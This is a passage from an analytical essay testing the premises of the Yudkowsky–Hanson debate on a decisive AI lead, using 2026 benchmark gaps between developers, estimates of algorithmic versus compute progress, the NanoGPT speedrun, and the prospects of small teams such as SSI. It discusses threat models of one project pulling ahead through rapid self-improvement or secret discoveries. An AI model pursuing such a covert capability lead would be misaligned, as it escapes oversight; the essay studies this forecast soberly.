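Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, more than 50% faster than the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to the frontier. But the scores don't show that progress sped up again in early 2026. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used for the open-weight study, the frontier rose from 153.5 in November 2025 to 159.4 in late April 2026, or about 14 points a year. From August 2025 to late October 2026, it rose from 150 to 169, or about 16 points a year.

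The discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI decided when an open model had caught up. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch AI used a bootstrap, which redraws the benchmark results at random many times, with repeats, and recalculates the scores each time. An open model counted as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these redraws. An open model that was probably a little worse could therefore pass as equal, which shortens the measured lag. The 8-point figure is the difference between the two best estimates, with no such allowance.

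Epoch AI reports that the lag grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching. Eight points in six months is 16 points a year, which is consistent with the pace of the frontier.

On 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 151.6 points, 7.8 behind the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind the frontier. A gap of 7.8 points over 191 days is just under 15 points a year.

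Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A closed model stays measurably better than every open model for roughly four months, and it takes six months for an open model to outscore it. The six-month figure is the right one to compare with a gap in points.

The study of Chinese models used yet another rule, counting models as equal if they are within one point of each other. This makes it misleading to compare the four-month lag for open-weight models with the seven-month lag for Chinese ones and conclude that Chinese developers are further behind. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two groups largely overlap, and much of the difference comes from the studies' different rules and time periods.

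### Standings in 2026

Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores allow a rough comparison of nine developers. The last column converts each gap into months at a rate of 15.5 points a year.

| Developer and model | Released | ECI | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
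| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10 |

Two companies were level at the front, and the others were between five and ten months behind. A single release can change these gaps quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September and that its Gemini 4 Argon, publicly released on 13 October, scored 166. The company gained nine points, or about seven months of frontier progress, in about six weeks. Flash is Google's line of smaller models, so its score probably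 understated what the company could do. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. The three companies were therefore within three points of one another, or a little over two months of frontier progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

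Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index. The ECI infers from the data how much each benchmark should count, whereas Artificial Analysis sets the weights itself. In the June version described by Artificial Analysis (2026), a test of professional work tasks counted for 20%, a test of computer work through a command line for 16%, and eight other tests for the rest. The choice of weights affects the results. In the week that Claude Fable 5 fell just short of first place on the ECI, it was nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model on the Intelligence Index.

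The two organisations agreed more closely in the autumn. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon on 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 59. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra but did no better on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents.

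A third ranking has a different leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology, quantitative trading and AI research. They still call Astra bad at software engineering. The top models are so close that the choice of tasks decides which one leads.

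### From months to capability

If the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of g each year, a developer that is m months ahead has a model that can handle tasks g^(m/12) times as long as its rival's can. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates from METR's data that task length had been doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year), and that for models from 2024 and 2025 it was doubling roughly every three and a half months (about tenfold a year). The table applies the formula to both rates, to one in between, and to a hypothetical rate far above both.

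| Growth in task length per year | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 3.2 | 15 |

If the length of the tasks that models can handle grows tenfold a year, a developer three months ahead can offer a model that handles eight-hour tasks while its rival's handles tasks of four and a half hours. If it grows fourfold a year and the developer has the same three-month lead, the rival's model would handle tasks of nearly six hours.

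The ECI gives a similar result. A three-month lead equaled about two points at the pace before April 2024 and equals nearly four at the pace since. If five points double the task length, four points multiply it by about 1.7, close to the 1.8 in the table. By the same conversion, the 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 meant that open models could complete tasks about a third as long as closed models could.

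The fourth premise of the forecast of a decisive lead is very fast self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's example of the brain copies, a one-day lead mattered only because the copies could do years of work in a day. Rivals have stayed within months of each other since 2024, but in that period the length of tasks AI models could complete grew perhaps tenfold a year. If it grew a hundredfold a year, the same lead in months would be a much larger gap in capability.

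The tenfold rate is uncertain. METR's tasks all involve coding, which AI companies have worked especially hard to improve. The forum post predicted that growth would fall back to its older rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer multiply their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) so quickly. A commenter there pointed out that the recent speed-up is less clear in the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where growth seemed to return to its earlier rate after o3. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check than in mathematics and programming. If the older rate returns, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.3.

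### Saturated tests and tuned models

When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, models of quite different ability get nearly the same score. Mantell and Stewart describe an example, a test in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, the best models in October 2026 won more than 90% of their games, so that setting hardly separates them any more. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models that Epoch AI tested won almost none.

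The ECI deals with this by adding harder benchmarks, but only a few at any time are hard enough to distinguish the best models. That may be why the error ranges for the top models are so lopsided. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro extends three points below its score and nine above. A leader could be further ahead than its score suggests if the tests that would show it don't exist yet.

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. If so, the real gap is larger than 8 points. Mantell and Stewart report evidence in the same direction from a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

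Hong repeated the trial in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the six. The two roughly tie on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Eleven tasks from a single employer are a small sample, but models that roughly tie on a general index can evidently differ considerably on a particular job.

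A model can also lead on the general index and trail in an important field. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the overall ECI with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it also set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software score matters more if AI will speed up AI research mainly by writing code.

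### Leads that matter at a threshold

For some purposes, a lead depends on who first passes a certain level and how long the others take to follow, rather than on the average gap. In Hong's trial, none of the six models met the employee standard, so even the one that was 17 points ahead could not yet replace an employee. If one developer's next model met that standard while its rivals' models fell just short, a gap of 17 points or less would separate a company that could automate the work from companies that could not.

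Cybersecurity may already be such a case. Mantell and Stewart report that on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October 2026. That put it about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier and 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though some of these scores come from only a few tests. For a skill that can do harm, the lag is the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with that skill. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* similarly argues that the American lead of about seven months over China is worth having, because even a short lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences.

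A model can also jump ahead in one part of a skill. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a model that could find software flaws on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (12 June 2026), Mythos was a big advance at exploiting flaws, but the evidence left it unclear whether it was ahead of the trend at discovering them. A single cybersecurity score would average the two abilities, although attackers care mostly about exploitation.

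### Internal models

Every public ranking depends on which models outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models.

Public rankings may also misstate the order of the leaders. If every company held its models back for the same length of time, the ranking would be out of date, but the gaps in it would be about right. If one company waits longer than the rest, its rivals look closer than they are. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview by April, but Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis calls the first public model of the same class, did not arrive until 9 June. For about two months, anyone who judged Anthropic by the models on general sale would have underrated it.

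The public leader changes every seven weeks, so a two-month lead is long by comparison. A project that followed the plan of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, would keep its old place on the ECI while it pulled ahead of its rivals, then jump when it released something.

Outsiders may still notice the effects of a model they cannot test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. But outsiders can see this effect only because people publish the flaws they fix. If a company used a model solely to improve its next one, outsiders would have no such evidence until the next model came out.

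## The premise that a few key insights are what matters

In the 2011 live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that the field needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect to get from weak AI to a machine that could match people. He based the guess on what an encyclopedia of cognitive science could and could not yet explain. He was sure the number was more than one and less than a thousand, and he doubted it was as high as a hundred. When Hanson objected that a machine in a basement would need a whole string of powerful discoveries to outcompete the world, Yudkowsky thought that one or two might be enough.

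He argued partly from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he thought was junk, and the rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, and five million years of separate evolution is too short to build much new machinery, yet chimpanzees do no science. He concluded that intelligence probably doesn't rest on a thousand separate deep principles.

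He also expected a mind to need little hardware. In December 2008 he wrote that someone could probably build a mind about as formidable as a person's on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps on one from 1996. His reasons were that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. He called the estimate a rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

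Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York is a good city because of thousands of particular things in it, and nobody could outdo it by building a better street plan in the desert. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, with a definite design and function. Hanson accepted that large insights exist, but he expected insights to follow something like a power law, with a few that help on a very wide range of problems and a great many smaller ones that help on narrow problems. He thought most of the value came from the smaller ones. He also observed that AI successes tended to come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

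The premise combines three claims: insights matter more than compute, progress comes in a few large steps, and the finished design is simple. Each could be true without the others, and they have held up to different degrees.

### Insights against compute

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used a type of neural network that was already decades old. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn argues that its makers' most important step was writing the code for graphics chips, which let them train a much bigger network in about a week. Over the next eight years, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months. This history closely fits Hanson's picture of old methods running on better hardware, and it would have surprised anyone who expected human-level AI to run on a desktop computer.

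Gains from better methods can be compared with growth in compute by expressing them as compute multipliers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Compute therefore grew by seven factors of ten and efficiency by a little over four, so methods supplied nearly 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. A critic of the estimate thinks a statistical bias may have inflated it about tenfold, which would lower the share to about a third.

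Estimates of the gain per year vary more. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three, all between roughly three- and fourfold. One is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, with wide error ranges. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, gives by far the highest figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, but that figure measures how quickly developers learn to match a capability that another model already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

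Compute in notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so by most of these estimates gains from better methods have roughly matched or exceeded that growth. The Epoch AI essay adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. This would support Yudkowsky's premise if better methods meant deep insights. But the estimates count anything that gets more out of the same compute, and the essay attributes much of the gain to better training data. One example is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

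At the frontier, compute looks more important still. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, into the contributions of its training compute, release period and developer, plus an unexplained remainder. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's score in the first period and 88% in the last. They estimate that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, and that methods shared across the field added a further 7.5-fold gain.

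The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues start from Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, but GPT-4 had come out that March and by most estimates took far more compute. At fourfold growth a year, compute would rise about 17-fold in two years. Combined with the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, that would reduce compute's share of the total gain, on a log scale, from about four fifths to just under three fifths. The last leading model they include, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model, so the frontier result leaves out reasoning, the largest recent change in method.

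The results for smaller models suggest a larger role for insight. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and some developers got dozens of times more from their compute than small competitors did. Better methods have reduced the compute needed for existing abilities much faster than they have produced new ones.

Gundlach and colleagues found a reason to doubt that compute and methods can be separated. They trained small LSTMs and small transformers and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017, reads one word at a time. The transformer, which nearly every leading language model now uses, looks at all the words of a passage at once. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grows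 with the size of the training run, so someone with little compute gains little from it.

By one estimate, all the progress in methods since 2012 is equivalent to about a 3,360-fold increase in computation at the budgets of 2023. It may be equivalent to only about a 20-fold increase for a run of 10¹⁶ operations, which a good desktop computer of 2008 could have done in a few days. The insights found since 2012 would therefore help much less on the kind of machine Yudkowsky had in mind.

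The claim that insights matter more than compute is refuted as an account of how developers reached today's AI. Thousands of researchers have looked for better methods since 2012 and found many, but nobody has reached the frontier without an enormous amount of compute.

### A few large steps or many small ones

The same experiments are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view that progress comes in large steps. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of about 350 to the 3,360-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training text, contributed another factor of four. These two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than twofold each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a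 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern budgets around 100,000 times larger. If the transformer's advantage stops growing between those scales, its share would be smaller.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows the small steps in far more detail. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a fixed level of error as fast as they can. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) covers May 2024 to March 2026, when 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The average record cut the time by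 only about 4%.

METR's researcher went through all the records with the help of Claude Code and graded how deep the idea behind each one was:

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the weights, which Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2 |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unobvious borrowing from another area | Giving the network extra information about pairs of neighbouring word fragments |
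| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expert knowledge | Increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Shallow | Adopting a software library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit |

Shallow and moderate records together gave a speedup of about 21-fold, and the deep and breakthrough records multiplied that by only about 1.5. One contestant got a 30% speedup mostly by moving the code to a newly released library.

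Most of the speedup also came from outside the contest. Ideas imported from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. The first 20 records included only one invention, Muon, while contestants caught up with published research. From January 2025 on, a third of the records were inventions.

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a language model quickly, are still finding small improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a dozen improvements already in the code by early 2025, when the record was three minutes, and describes how contestants cut the time by another 20% between July and October of that year. In a July 2026 note, METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contestants that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving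 the training time would take about 70 such steps, or 1,100 hours. METR had expected the work per step to increase as the easy ideas ran out, but it has stayed roughly level. By August, the total speedup since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 had reached about 700-fold, according to METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026).

This pattern looks much like Hanson's thousands of small insights, but the contest is a biased test of whether a few key insights matter most. It began with a transformer, so it could not capture the largest step, the invention of the transformer. Its models are tiny by current standards, so a method that helps only in large runs would hardly show up. The grades also cover only what the contestant did, which leaves out the sophisticated work that went into the library behind that 30% speedup. The record also omits ideas that failed.

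Both sets of evidence fit the power law that Hanson described in 2008, with one or two very large steps and a long tail of small ones. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's count of about ten. A generous list of large steps since 2011 might include five: training on graphics chips, the transformer, the discovery that performance rises predictably with scale, training on human feedback, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Another judge could count as few as two or as many as twelve.

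Reasoning models are the best recent case of a large step. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of these models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, but some of the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasons at length, and that the estimated gain depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed.

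Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about the steps and wrong about what would follow from them. In his account, a team that found the key insight would soon have a machine far ahead of everyone else's. But getting from the first transformer in 2017 to GPT-4 took six years and a great deal of money. Several rivals had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

### A simple design

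The claim that the finished design would be simple has held up best. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is essentially one very large transformer, and a few hundred lines of code can define such a network. Developers use the same design for text, speech and images. By contrast, AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, combined two kinds of network with a separate search procedure and could only play Go.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Hanson's view did not allow for something like GPT-3, because Hanson thought a system would need separate training in many fields. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler design and wider abilities than even he had argued for. The debate volume has no clear prediction about simplicity, but it does have one about breadth. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a human biology researcher without also building something that could learn many other jobs. So far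 he has been right, since the models that write the best software are general models that also write essays and answer medical questions.

The training data that goes into that simple design is evidence for Hanson's view. Choosing the mixture of human writing to train on takes specialized skill. 1a3orn notes that the report on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture. Companies that prepare training data have become large businesses, and one of them, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Yudkowsky's argument from the genome may be right about the learning program, which is small, but it doesn't follow that what the program has to learn is small too.

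A simple AI design is weaker evidence for a decisive lead than it was in the 2011 debate. If a short program does the learning and its results depend mostly on data and chips, a rival with enough money can build something similar.

### An insight that would make today's compute unnecessary

Yudkowsky still holds that a mind needs little hardware. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he accepted that recent results had come from using huge amounts of compute and that the near future would probably look the same. He attributed this to researchers' limited ability to find more efficient methods, not to any fact about computer science, but added that "cognitive limitations are also facts and often stable ones".

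1a3orn found this reply unconvincing as a defence of the original forecast, because anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would still have been very surprised by the next 15 years. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his call for international limits on large clusters of chips, which would push researchers towards better algorithms. He could answer that slowing the brute-force route gains time even if the algorithmic route stays open. His reply could still be true as a claim about what is possible.

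The best evidence that a few key insights are what matters is the human brain, which learns from far less text than any language model and runs on about 20 watts. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts a conservative upper limit on what a human-level AI would need at 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what one high-end gaming graphics card can do. A commenter objected that graphics cards are badly suited to the sparse, scattered signalling of neurons, so the comparison overstates what they can do. Even 10¹⁴ is a thousand or more times what a 2008 desktop could manage, so Yudkowsky's figure needs an algorithm much better than the brain's. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that he misunderstands the physical limits on computation and underrates how much work a synapse does for the energy it uses. If the brain is already close to those limits, there is less room for a large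 improvement, though its algorithm could still be wasteful even if its hardware is efficient.

Running a mind is also a different problem from finding one. People already run capable language models on laptops, but developers used millions of times more compute to train them. Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop was about running a mind. To pull ahead, a small project would also have to find the program with little compute.

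The claim that some future insight will make today's compute unnecessary has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, though years of searching without finding one make it somewhat less likely. Such an insight should show its value in small experiments, which is where the most people have looked. Speedrun contestants can test an idea in a couple of minutes, and after two years their 31-fold gain consists mostly of modest improvements.

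If researchers' own limits are holding back the search for key insights, an AI that thinks better than they do might find what they have missed. In August 2026, METR looked for early signs of this in the public records of seven long-running optimisation problems, including the speedrun, a chess engine and the theory of matrix multiplication. Discoveries of software flaws had sped up sharply that year, and mathematics somewhat, but METR found no clear speed-up in any of the seven. AI agents had contributed to five speedrun records, and METR graded the four it examined in detail as shallow or moderate, no different from a typical recent human contribution. METR also warned that AI companies may be making such discoveries without publishing them. A company that had found a way to do without most of its compute would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

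## The premise that a small team could build advanced AI

Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" was partly a forecast that a small group, not a large industry, would build the first powerful AI. Paul Christiano cites page 436 of the debate volume for this view and notes that Yudkowsky expressed it in many places. Yudkowsky acted on it in 2000, when he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised donations to build a safe, self-improving AI itself.

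Yudkowsky's reasons concerned people as much as computers. In his 2013 report, he observed that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a ten-thousand-person corporation. One explanation he considered was that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", and everyone else senses that those places are taken. He admitted that this explanation wasn't overwhelmingly plausible, but he was fairly confident that science gains very little from adding more people.

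He reasoned about computing power in a similar way. All the brains on Earth together perform something like 10²⁶ operations a second, which no project could match. But most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years learning what others already know and much of the day on other things. Even a brilliant brain wastes most of its power when it works on tasks that evolution never prepared it for. A chess program running on 2.8 billion operations a second could far outplay Garry Kasparov, whose brain might perform 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky suspected that, after these deductions, a "moderately well-funded project" could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to such problems. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which only the largest companies could afford in 2024, performs about 10²⁰ operations a second. That would match humanity only if people effectively apply no more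 than a millionth of their brainpower to such problems.

### Staff and money at the frontier

Small teams did make some of the discoveries behind today's AI. The table gives the number of people credited on some landmark models and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

| Model | Year | People credited | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| The first transformer | 2017 | 8 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
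| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | almost 300 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | over 3,000 | not published |

Credit lists have also become more generous. For example, GPT-4's includes lawyers and product managers. Still, the growth surprised people who had expected small teams to keep up. In 2022 a developer of the LessWrong forum guessed that nine smart people could probably build a cutting-edge system within one or two years, since a training run cost around $10 million. When OpenAI published the GPT-4 credits ten months later, the developer accepted them as evidence against the guess, but still expected many small groups to stay less than 12 months behind.

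Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI put the cost of training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about $490 million. It also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A small group that could afford one large run would still have to pay for the experiments needed to choose that run.

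OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that it had grown to more than 3,000 by then, and that almost every other expense was negligible next to the cost of its graphics chips. He also wrote that fewer than 20 people built and launched Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks. That team began with OpenAI's models and chips, so its speed is weaker support for Yudkowsky's remark about startups than it appears.

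### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that competed with the best American models on many tests, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it had used (2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks) by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took the result as the price of matching the leaders.

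DeepSeek said in its technical report that its cost figure for V3 covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of developing V3.

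The V3 training run was impressively efficient. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours, on slightly better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and was no better on most tests. But developers that follow the leaders usually pay less than the leaders did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which would put V3 roughly on trend. Amodei runs a rival company and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, but his rate matches estimates of progress in methods by people with less at stake.

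DeepSeek credited about 200 people on V3, far fewer than the largest developers employ. It has shown that a few hundred skilled people with a great many chips can get within a year of the frontier, but not that they can lead. In mid-2026, its best model was about nine months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores.

### Safe Superintelligence

Among today's companies, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is probably the closest to the project Yudkowsky had in mind. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it was ready. The company had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion that September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*.

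FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the staff of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at about 50 and its funding at about $8 billion, or some $160 million per employee. By early December 2026, SSI had released no model, product or research paper. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, then left to join Meta, about a year after SSI was founded.

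Sutskever made the case for a small company in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that AlexNet had needed two graphics chips and the first transformer no more than 64. He also argued that larger rivals use much of their compute for serving customers and for their products, so their research advantage is smaller than their budgets suggest.

Sutskever's next deal made SSI look more like its rivals. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that it was investing in SSI and that access to its newest chips would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Small experiments may have been enough to find the idea, but he evidently thinks developing it will take a very large computer. Thinking Machines, another young company, also agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, which would use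 as much power as a very large data centre.

Nvidia says it invested after seeing SSI's closely guarded research. This is only weak evidence that SSI has found something, because Nvidia also gains a customer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's chips. Globes also reported in August that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company's first model within days. The model did not appear, and FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will have shown nothing by the end of 2028 and does not expect it to reach the frontier until around 2031.

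SSI's secrecy makes its progress hard to judge, because a small company could publish nothing for two years whether it was close to a breakthrough or its research had stalled. SSI has shown that a famous researcher can raise billions for a team of 50, but it has not yet shown that the team can build advanced AI.

### A small team with many AI agents

AI agents might make the small-team premise plausible again. In 2022 the LessWrong developer suggested that a team with exclusive access to a better version of Codex might outperform other software teams three- to fivefold, then use that advantage to improve its AI further. Christiano replied that this was closer to Hanson's UberTool than to Yudkowsky's forecast. He thought even a threefold advantage was too high an estimate, and noted that companies were selling these tools to everyone rather than keeping them to themselves.

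The tools have improved enormously since then. Another participant in the 2022 discussion had said it would be silly to claim that eight programmers without the right background could build a state-of-the-art compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a chip can run, in two years. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described setting 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler together. For about $20,000 they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The compiler was not state of the art, as the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those from the standard compiler with all optimisations switched off. The agents had also used the standard compiler to check their work. But one person had supervised a project that would normally occupy a team.

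Developing a frontier model is different, because the answer isn't known in advance and every promising idea has to be tested on expensive chips. Agents can write the code for more experiments, but they don't make the experiments cheaper. Agents also need chips to run on, so when they replace researchers, the size of a developer's workforce depends on its computing budget, which favours large companies. Those companies can also use their best internal models months before an outside team can buy anything as good.

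A few dozen people might therefore do work that now takes thousands, but most likely at a company with an enormous amount of compute. A team with few people and little money would need a method that uses very few chips.

### Christiano and Byrnes on what the record shows

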